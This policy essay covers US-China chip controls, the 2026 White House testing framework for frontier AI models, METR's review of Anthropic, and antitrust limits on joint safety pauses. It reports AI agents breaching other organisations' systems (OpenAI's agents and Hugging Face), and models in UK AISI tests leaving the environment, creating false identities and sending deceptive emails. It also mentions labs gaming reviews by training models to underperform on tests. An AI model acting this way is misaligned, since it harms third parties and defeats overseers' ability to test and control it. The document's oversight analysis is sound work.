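Strict controls give the United States a bigger lead in both columns. Huang's argument works only if the controls themselves move China from the first column to the second, and even then the lead is fivefold either way. Beijing restricted H200 imports even when Washington allowed them, so it seems determined to build its own industry whatever American policy is, which makes the case for selling look weaker.

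Even with the fee, the most advanced chips stayed off limits, and the November rule was the toughest step of Trump's second term. But H20 policy went from a ban to a paid licence in about four months, and H200 policy changed within a year. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the next restriction would also be negotiable.

### Trading chips for limits on AI

If chip access is for sale, the United States could ask China to slow its AI development in return, which would be more useful than money. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced AI, but a slowdown by American labs alone would let Chinese labs catch up.

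In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Computing power is the obvious thing to throttle, since American export controls already cover it.

Suppose, for example, that American labs are a year ahead of Chinese ones. If both countries slow down equally, China stays a year behind. If China refuses to slow down and the Americans do so anyway, it catches up, so refusing looks attractive. A threat to cut off chips and rented computing power makes refusing worse, because China might then fall two or three years behind. The United States could also offer to ease its controls if China agrees, which would make the deal better for Beijing.

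The proposal differs from the H200 licences because it would require certain conduct from China in return. It is closer to the 1987 sanctions on Japan, which Washington imposed to change Japanese behaviour and partly lifted when that behaviour changed.

Rhodium attributes a rival view to Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls. On this view, the United States can risk slowing its own labs only if it also holds China back, so it should tighten chip controls as far as possible. But if Washington means to keep the controls whatever China does, it can't use them as a bargaining offer, because China would gain nothing from agreeing.

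The threat might fail for several reasons. In the China Focus essay, Charlie Andrade uses the political scientist William Norris's three conditions for economic pressure to work: the target must need the trade more than the country applying the pressure does, it must have no good substitute, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. Andrade thinks the tariffs and export controls of the past decade met none of them. China supplies about 70 percent of the world's rare earths, which electronics makers need, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. Stuttaford thought it might do so again in response to the November rule.

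The second condition depends on time. In Rhodium's figures, strict controls would more than triple the American lead in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, but would raise it only from threefold to fivefold if production grows quickly. So the threat would weaken as Chinese factories improve, which gives Beijing a reason to stall.

The third condition may be the hardest. A limit on AI development is a much larger demand than buying a fifth of one's chips from abroad, and China's government treats technological independence as a matter of survival. Beijing would also need a way to verify that American labs were slowing down. After the 15 percent deal, Chinese officials might doubt that Washington would keep allowing chip exports if opinion in Congress changed.

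Andrade would rely on shared danger instead of pressure. Both governments would suffer from an AI system that nobody could control, and only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work near the frontier. Andrade proposes an incident hotline and common tests for dangerous abilities. These measures would require much less of both sides and would probably be easier to agree on, but they would not by themselves slow anyone down.

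### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May they discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing. According to Stan, the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up.

Before the second meeting, in Washington in September, Anthropic's chief executive warned about Chinese dominance, and Chinese state media called the warning a "Cold War playbook". Trump dismissed calls to slow down. In *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), a collection of short forecasts from a Washington think tank, Kevin Allison expected at best a working group, a hotline or a framework for more talks, because the two governments mean different things by "risk". The result was close to his forecast. The United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree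 to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

The third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, came days after the new rule on data centres. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control. Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America, in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), noted that no written statement included this agreement. In 2024, Biden and Xi had put a narrower promise in writing, that a human would always decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

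Neither government announced any link between chips and limits on AI at these meetings, so nobody has yet tested Salib's idea. Washington has also lost some bargaining power because Nvidia has already stopped the H200 shipments that it could have threatened to block. It can still grant or refuse licences to the overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, and the data centre operators have until mid-February 2027 to get them.

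## What frontier AI labs have agreed with the US government

Frontier labs let the United States government test some of their most capable models before release. President Trump ordered the arrangement in June 2026, and the White House settled the terms in August but has not published them. Taking part is officially voluntary. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. In late June OpenAI agreed to release its next models only to customers the government had vetted.

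### Promises before 2026

In July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to the White House to announce safety promises. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented them as a step towards an executive order and legislation. Some involved outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller, who reported on the event, noted that nobody had specified who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

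Researchers later scored companies on how well their practices matched these promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, each scored at least 60 percent. The average score for protecting model weights was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Some low scores may reflect secrecy, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail.

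The testing agreements that followed were narrower but gave officials models to examine. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 it made similar agreements with several leading developers, according to the accounting firm EY. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements left out other frontier labs and did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

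### The order of June 2026

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI safety on his first day back in office. By May 2026 his staff had drafted a new one that would have given the government 90 days to review a model. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that Trump delayed signing after objections from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser. The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to 30 days.

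The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text. Trump told officials to build a classified set of tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to choose the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework under which labs could:

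- ask whether a model they were developing qualified;
- give the government access to it for up to 30 days;
- help choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, depending on how long only the partners have access.

Trump also stated in the order that this part of it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security, a legal journal, argued that he could not have authorised it. A president needs a law as the basis for requiring permission before release, and the order named none.

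### Anthropic's withdrawal and OpenAI's limited release

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, the same kind of law it applies to advanced chips, against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, described the measure as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Americans lost access too, probably because an online service usually can't tell which of its users are foreign citizens. The models were off the market for 19 days.

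Security was a plausible reason for suspending the model, which the Congressional Research Service describes as having advanced cyber capabilities. Transformer's commentary *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the ban continued a feud with Anthropic. The company had insisted on some limits on how the military could use its models, and the administration had responded by calling it a supply chain risk. The link to the feud is only a guess. But because other labs could not be sure what had provoked the ban, they could learn little from it about which conduct to avoid.

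RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI then confirmed, on 26 June, that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of trusted organisations vetted by the government. OpenAI said it did not think this should become "the long-term default" but considered it the best way to get the models to more people. Anthropic's models were still unavailable that week, so OpenAI had a recent example of what could happen to a lab that displeased the government.

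### What the August framework reportedly contains

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that it had not disclosed the document, the test measures or a starting date. The next day officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of the contents from news reports and a person familiar with the briefing. Combined with the June order, they give this picture:

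| Question | What the order and the reports indicate |
|---|---|
| Which models? | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk; neither term has a clear definition |
| What does a lab give? | Access for up to 30 days to a model that is nearly ready for release |
| What does it get? | Government testing, a say in choosing trusted partners, and probably less risk of a sudden ban |
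| Who tests? | Officials from several agencies, with the NSA's director deciding which models qualify |
| What do they measure? | Ability in cyberattacks, through classified tests |
| What does refusal cost? | Nothing under the order |

Labs may be giving up more in this bargain than the table shows. During the review, the model is to stay in a high-security environment, with detailed records of who uses it and limited access for the company's own employees. Labs use their unreleased models to write code and do research, so if the limits on staff are strict, a lab would have to do without its best tool for up to a month. But such limits would fill a gap in earlier proposals, which mostly ignored what a lab does with a model before release.

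The Congressional Research Service adds that participants may face probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the weaknesses the lab found in it. In return, they get closer help from defence and civilian agencies. The government offers no money and no protection from antitrust law, so this bargain is less like SEMATECH than like the 1986 suspension of the dumping cases, when Japanese companies accepted minimum prices to avoid duties.

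The tests also cover only part of what governments want from labs. Officials can learn from a high score on cyberattack tests that a model could be dangerous if misused, but not whether it would disobey its users' instructions or help someone make a biological weapon, or how well the lab protects the model's weights.

A lab can refuse, but it can't be sure how the government would respond. Anthropic's 19 days off the market show what the government can do when a model worries it. A lab that agrees also loses ground if its rivals do not. If it is two months ahead of the next lab and waits 30 days while the other does not, it loses half its lead. The companies therefore have some reason to prefer a review that applies to all of them, even one they dislike.

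### Voluntary or not

The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 announcement, argued that Trump had created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". In October, an article in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, reached much the same conclusion about the "de facto AI model licensing system". So did *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration seemed to be heading for something more burdensome than Biden's rules.

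The government's position rests on the labs' consent and on the text of the order, which disclaims any licensing. Its defenders could add that both interventions happened in June, before the framework existed. A settled procedure might make such interventions rarer.

In 1988, a GATT panel judged MITI's informal requests to companies by the reasons the companies had to comply and by how much the outcome depended on the government. By that test, the limited release of GPT-5.6 looks like a government restriction. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, and it made clear that it would not have chosen such a process for the long term. The August framework is harder to judge because outsiders don't know what officials told the companies about the consequences of declining.

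The arrangement may give labs less protection than a licence would. An applicant for an ordinary licence can usually read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Trump's order, like most, creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government. The published text contains no promise that Commerce will leave a model alone after the lab hands it over and it passes the tests. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" made up of interventions in particular companies without clear rules.

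### The September commitment

At the end of September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It followed a series of incidents in which the labs' models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. In one, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the companies promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and to keep them from hacking into systems. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent board committee review reports on those controls.

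This commitment covers more kinds of danger than the June order, but the parties announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the labs' "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described it as a start. Trump still opposes federal legislation.

The commitment carries no penalty, but the courts may impose one. Lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, arguing that the company is responsible even though its agents acted on their own. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the plaintiffs have to find out what the company knew beforehand.

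### Do the labs want rules that hurt smaller rivals?

Several critics suspect the big labs of using safety rules to protect their position. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that a licensing regime can become a "competitive moat that protects incumbents". If preparing a model for review cost $10 million, it would take 0.1 percent of annual sales from a lab with $10 billion and 10 percent from one with $100 million. SEMATECH's minimum dues also took a larger share of sales from small chip companies, most of which stayed out.

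Keeping the review rules secret also gives big companies an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only they have read the rules. They can design their next models with the review in mind, while smaller labs have to guess what it requires.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump in a letter to publish the framework. The signatories of the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, ranged from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts, but wanted the standards, requirements and structure made public. They warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could enable "regulatory capture", in which regulated companies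 steer their regulator. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

The best reply to the charge is that the present arrangement mostly burdens the big labs. According to Nolan's sources, it leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and many smaller developers make. Companies trying to catch up may therefore face fewer obstacles than the leaders. The September commitment binds only the six companies that signed it. Anthropic, which has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, was the lab that lost its models in June.

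Some open-weight developers see their exclusion as a disadvantage, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has effectively approved. The exclusion is also odd on security grounds because, as Nolan notes, the review would not cover the Chinese open-weight models that Washington worries about most.

The charge is stronger against the laws that labs have asked for. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a blueprint for federal rules that OpenAI published on the day Trump signed his order. OpenAI has since called for mandatory national requirements. These could bind firms that had no part in negotiating them, and OpenAI would spend less than any other firm to comply with detailed rules it already follows.

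But a company can gain from a rule that the public also needs. American chip makers in the 1980s openly wanted higher prices, but they were partly right that MITI influenced what Japanese companies bought. It makes more sense to ask who a particular rule would burden. A rule that applies only to models above a certain level of danger would spare most small companies, whatever the motives of the labs that proposed it.

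### The 1983 note and the 1986 letter

The arrangement looks a good deal like the chip promises of the 1980s on paper:

| | Kodama's note, 1983 | Side letter, 1986 | AI arrangement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Recommendations | Agreement without the figure | Executive order |
| Text kept from the public | A promise to "encourage" purchases | The 20 percent expectation | The framework and the test scores that count |
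| Target | None | A market share in five years | A classified score that decides which models officials review |
| Penalty in the text | None | None | None published |
| Penalty in practice | None | Tariffs on $300 million of goods | Export controls, used before the framework existed |
| Who measured | No agreed method | The industry and both governments | The NSA and other agencies |

There is a better reason to keep the tests classified than there was to keep the 1986 side letter secret, which the two governments did to avoid political embarrassment. If labs knew the exact test questions, a lab that wanted to avoid the review could train its model to do badly on them. This reason does not apply to the rest of the framework, such as who reviews a model and what happens after the 30 days.

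Secrecy also affects different people this time. The secrecy of the side letter mainly hurt the American government, which was a party to the letter. In 2026 the government and the big labs know the terms, but Congress, the public and smaller labs do not. If a lab broke the terms and officials overlooked it, few people would be in a position to object. In the 1980s the SIA raised such objections, publishing the foreign share of the Japanese market and complaining when that share stalled.

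The 1987 tariffs were also easier to understand than the ban on Anthropic's models. Washington tied one part to dumping and the other to market share, so Japan knew roughly what it had to do. The government could run its chip policy this way only because prices and market shares are numbers, whereas nobody has a comparable unit for the safety of a model. Even when the two governments disagreed over the share, both were adding up chip sales in dollars, so they could settle part of the dispute by agreeing on whose figures to use.

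### What METR could see at Anthropic

The best evidence on how far an outsider can check a frontier lab comes from a review unrelated to the government's framework. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed Anthropic several times at the company's invitation.

In 2025 METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts of its report and filled in a checklist of assurances, whose answers METR could not publish. METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. In May 2026 METR found that Anthropic's latest report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of using AI to speed up AI research (METR, 2026).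 Anthropic had relied on a survey of how people used its models. METR criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

The next review went much further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

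Their main question was whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI. This matters for safety because a lab whose models improve much faster has less time to test each one. METR compared the recent growth of Anthropic's scores, on an index that combines many tests, with growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The answer depended on the method:

| Method | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
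|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| Range allowing for statistical error | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

An estimate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in almost two at its earlier pace. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the increase, which would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and that other changes caused the rest. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look too steep, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

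The public can see these results but not most of the key evidence for them. The terms of the review let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public, and let METR disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company described its cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, and it may also be a safety concern, since publishing such information could speed up a race between developers. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's account of how well the evidence supports the conclusion.

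*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) gives an example of what an outsider with access can add. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than double. In a private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly exceed it. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public statement accurately described the company's best estimate, but a reader would not have guessed how close that estimate was to two.

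METR also disagreed with Anthropic over a threshold in the company's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed so far. The timing suggests that the review influenced this statement, though Anthropic may have been about to make it anyway.

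METR had better access than the American negotiators of the 1980s, who could not even collect prices in 1982. But it had no legal powers, and if a lab withdrew its invitation, METR could only tell the public. By contrast, Commerce could reopen a dumping case against a company that broke its agreement, and a Japanese exporter who lied about prices on MITI's forms risked prison.

### Why safety is harder to measure than a price

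The pace of progress is one of the easier things to measure, because labs already score their models on many tests. Even so, work on METR's website concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure" as they improve. Safety is harder still to measure, because it depends on what a model will do in situations nobody has tried.

Testing can show that a model is dangerous but can't easily show that it is safe. If testers run a model 3,000 times and it never does anything harmful, they can say with 95 percent confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs (the usual rule is three divided by the number of trials). If customers use it a million times a day, there could still be up to 1,000 harmful acts a day. The calculation also assumes that customers use the model much as the testers did, but criminals will use it differently.

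A low score may also mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A model that fails to break into a computer in an hour might succeed in a day, or with better tools. Officials who see a nearly finished model for 30 days will learn about that version, which the lab may then improve. By contrast, the chip investigators were checking past sale prices, such as $0.75 for a DRAM in mid-1985, which didn't depend on how they investigated.

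Models can behave unexpectedly during tests. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and some safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created false identities on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and sent deceptive emails. The institute's researchers still don't fully understand why the models left the test environment. The tests revealed something important that the researchers could not have expressed as a score in advance.

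These difficulties also affect what a government can punish. When Japan missed its market-share target, the next quarter's figures showed it. A lab's neglect of safety may not show for years, or until an accident, so a penalty would have to depend on how the lab tested and guarded its models. That conduct is easier to check, because an auditor can confirm that a lab ran a test, limited access to the weights or reported an incident, much as SEMATECH's accountant confirmed that members had paid their dues. But a lab could do all of this and still release a dangerous model.

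### Proposals for better checking

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that research centres funded by the Defense Department, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on money from the labs. Government officials would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. The extra review would use up some of the 30 days, a delay the paper treats as manageable.

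Regulators could make the standard clearer by publishing, say, four fixed levels of dangerous ability and attaching duties to each. If a model could break into a typical company's network without human help, for example, the lab might have to guard its weights more tightly and limit its release. Labs would know in advance what they had to do, as chip makers did when the CHIPS Act barred them from expanding advanced production in China by more than 5 percent. OpenAI has similarly asked for shared standards on when development should slow or stop.

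Deciding when a model has reached a level is difficult. Anthropic wrote its own threshold and had all the evidence, yet METR thought the company might have crossed it months before saying so. Levels can also go out of date. SEMATECH's first milestone was a line width that other American firms had been using in products they sold since 1986.

Resident examiners would help with that judgement. American bank regulators keep staff permanently at the largest banks, where they can ask for documents at any time. METR had two and a half people working at one lab for eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's work. Examiners with legal authority could stay all year and read the evidence that Anthropic removed from the public version. They could also check between releases, when no one else does, whether a lab had kept its promises.

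An examiner who works inside a company for years may come to see things its way, and the few people qualified for the job could earn far more at the labs. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems would give attackers a target. Officials who know every competitor's secrets can be tempted to manage competition among them, as MITI did when it used exporters' cost reports and its own forecasts to hold down production.

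Giving examiners the power to demand documents would probably require an act of Congress. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House in July, would provide for federal oversight of the development and release of frontier models. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-sponsor, told Nolan that this work belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". House Speaker Mike Johnson said after the White House signing in September that consensus on AI legislation had been "elusive".

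## Proposals for a joint safety body for AI labs

Under the 2026 arrangements, officials deal with one lab and one model at a time. Other proposals would have the labs do safety work together instead. Kevin Frazier wants a research consortium like SEMATECH. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards body of their own. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would go furthest, with the United States, its allies and the companies building the most advanced models in a single project. Antitrust law is an obstacle to some of this cooperation, though a smaller one than the labs' commercial interests.

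### Frazier's "SEMATECH for AI"

Frazier's article in The Fulcrum proposes a body that would do research rather than make rules. It would study approaches to AI beyond large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), develop tests of what models can do, and reduce duplicated work among labs, universities and non-profits. Frazier would limit it to early-stage research that companies neglect, require it to share the results widely, and close it once it had finished its work. Private companies would have to contribute substantial funding. Frazier names no budget but praises SEMATECH's formula, in which members paid dues and the government matched them.

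Frazier concludes from SEMATECH that government should not pick winners or manage research in detail, and that it can sometimes do the most good by giving companies a reason to cooperate voluntarily and then not interfering.

SEMATECH's history supports the first lesson better than the second. The Pentagon paid about half of SEMATECH's costs for nearly a decade and threatened to withhold money until the board appointed a chief executive. One of Frazier's figures also needs care. Intel reported that putting $17 million into SEMATECH had saved it $300 million, but its dues were probably close to $15 million a year, so $17 million can't be everything it paid.

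For AI safety, the bigger problem is deciding what the consortium should research. Better tests would help people find dangerous models. But a consortium that found a successor to today's language models would speed up the AI race, and the successor might be more dangerous than current models.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The labs already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research and drafts common practices. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about risks, though Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works.

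The Forum's work is voluntary, and it cannot make a member test a model, publish a failure or delay a release. Just Security's summer 2026 article *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that neither Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), nor any start-up is a member.

The Forum has struggled even with a problem that all its members want to solve. American labs accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of stronger American ones. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months and that distillation had helped cut the lead to four to six months. To stop it, the labs would need to share information about suspicious accounts. Meserole said that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing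 how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

Antitrust law may not be the only obstacle to cooperation between AI labs. Labs that want an exemption have a reason to stress the legal risk, and Just Security accepts that competition and personal rivalries may also hinder cooperation.

### A standards body without a regulator behind it

In July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for regulating AI. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the federal government's role. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) traces the idea to a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google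 DeepMind, who modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

The planned name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Relaying a report in The Information, 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, explains that the White House had considered a regulator run jointly with industry and had even drafted an order. The work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected. Officials then told the three labs to agree on standards among themselves first. The new body would:

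- support outside testing of models before release;
- set rules for reporting safety and security incidents;
- spell out how labs should carry out the promises they have already made;
- certify independent auditors.

The planners have not settled whether the authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but part of the working group thinks the center lacks the resources. The planners also have to define what counts as a frontier model. Under current plans, Meta and many developers of open models would not be included in the first round of assessments, and some people in the industry fear that the body will still become a barrier to smaller rivals.

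The comparison with FINRA is misleading in one important way, because a lab could leave the proposed body and go on selling its models unless customers or the government insisted on membership. American law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to belong to FINRA, so a stockbroker it expels loses the business. FINRA can also fine its members, and a federal agency supervises it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan for a body "without government oversight", which the labs hope to launch by early 2027.

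### Which agreements could break antitrust law

The main antitrust statute is the Sherman Act of 1890. A court applying it to rival companies first looks for an agreement. A lab that decides alone to stop training a model has not made an agreement, even if its rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

If the court finds an agreement, it applies one of two standards. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal "per se", which means that the court will not listen to excuses. Courts judge most other agreements by the rule of reason and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead's analysis of the main kinds of safety agreement comes out roughly like this:

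| Agreement between labs | What could go wrong | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Testing each other's models | Access to an unreleased model could reveal a rival's plans | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Sharing incident reports | The reports could include release dates or prices | Rule of reason, probably lawful |
| Delaying a release or pausing development | Customers get fewer or later products | Possibly illegal per se |

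In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but only on models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in the Lawfare article *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that they may have avoided unreleased models for fear of regulators.

Pauses are much harder to defend under antitrust law. Felstead takes four versions from a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Suppose a test shows that one lab's new model can help someone make a biological weapon. If every lab then chose for itself whether to pause, there would be no agreement to challenge. If a contract required all the labs to stop work on similar models, a court might treat it like a deal between oil companies to close their wells. The labs could instead each promise a shared auditor to stop whenever any lab's model failed. That is a little safer legally, because an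 outsider would be applying fixed tests, but one lab's failure would still stop the others. If a law required the pause, labs that obeyed it would break no antitrust rule.

Labs that agree to a pause may not be able to defend it under antitrust law by showing that it protects the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a society of engineers' argument that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because low bids led to unsafe buildings. One respondent to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's survey of antitrust experts, *AI & Antitrust* (2026), cites this case as a reason judges and agencies may not be allowed to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

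### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects conduct within stated limits. Felstead's 2025 paper and Lawfare article propose four ways to create one:

- **Widen the joint research law.** The 1984 act, as Congress extended it in 1993, already covers a good deal of joint testing. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so Congress would have to add an exception for safety pauses that are temporary and open to review.
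- **Copy the cybersecurity law.** Since 2015, companies have been able to share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. A similar law could cover the dangers of AI models.
- **Issue new guidelines.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. New ones could cover AI safety.
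- **Ask first.** A lab can describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a letter stating whether the department would challenge it.

The last two options need no act of Congress, but they offer less protection. Guidelines do not bind private plaintiffs or state governments, and Just Security warns that a letter can take months. The old guidelines also offered automatic protection mainly to groups with no more than a fifth of the market, which would not help the leading labs.

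In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill based on the second idea. Banks's office (2026) calls the bill "narrowly tailored". The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) lists six kinds of risk, including theft by hostile countries, help with biological or cyber weapons, and loss of human control. Under the bill, companies could share information about these risks and agree to delay or limit the training or release of a model.

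The labs would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before starting a delay, but they would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret, and the bill sets no limit on how long a delay could last. The government could sue to stop a delay if the labs failed to justify it or if it would probably make the risks worse.

To justify the delay, the labs would have to prove that reducing the risk was their "exclusive purpose", with no more than an insubstantial part of the delay serving other purposes. That could be hard for a lab that was also short of computing power or glad to have more time to fix a product, and such a lab might lose its protection. So the bill could leave honest labs worried about losing protection and give the public little chance to notice dishonest ones.

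A Just Security article argues that these safeguards are strong enough to prevent abuse, but it was written by people who had developed an earlier version of the proposal and advised the sponsors. Its best argument is about speed. The agencies issued guidance on sharing cybersecurity information in April 2014, and Congress passed a law on the subject 20 months later. By the summer of 2026, the agencies had issued nothing similar for AI.

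### What officials and critics have said

Felstead hoped that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson would be sympathetic, because Ferguson had voted against withdrawing the 2000 guidelines. But in August 2026 Ferguson said that competition among AI developers looked healthy and that the larger risks were in chips, power and construction (Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*, 2026). In September he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety regulation and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

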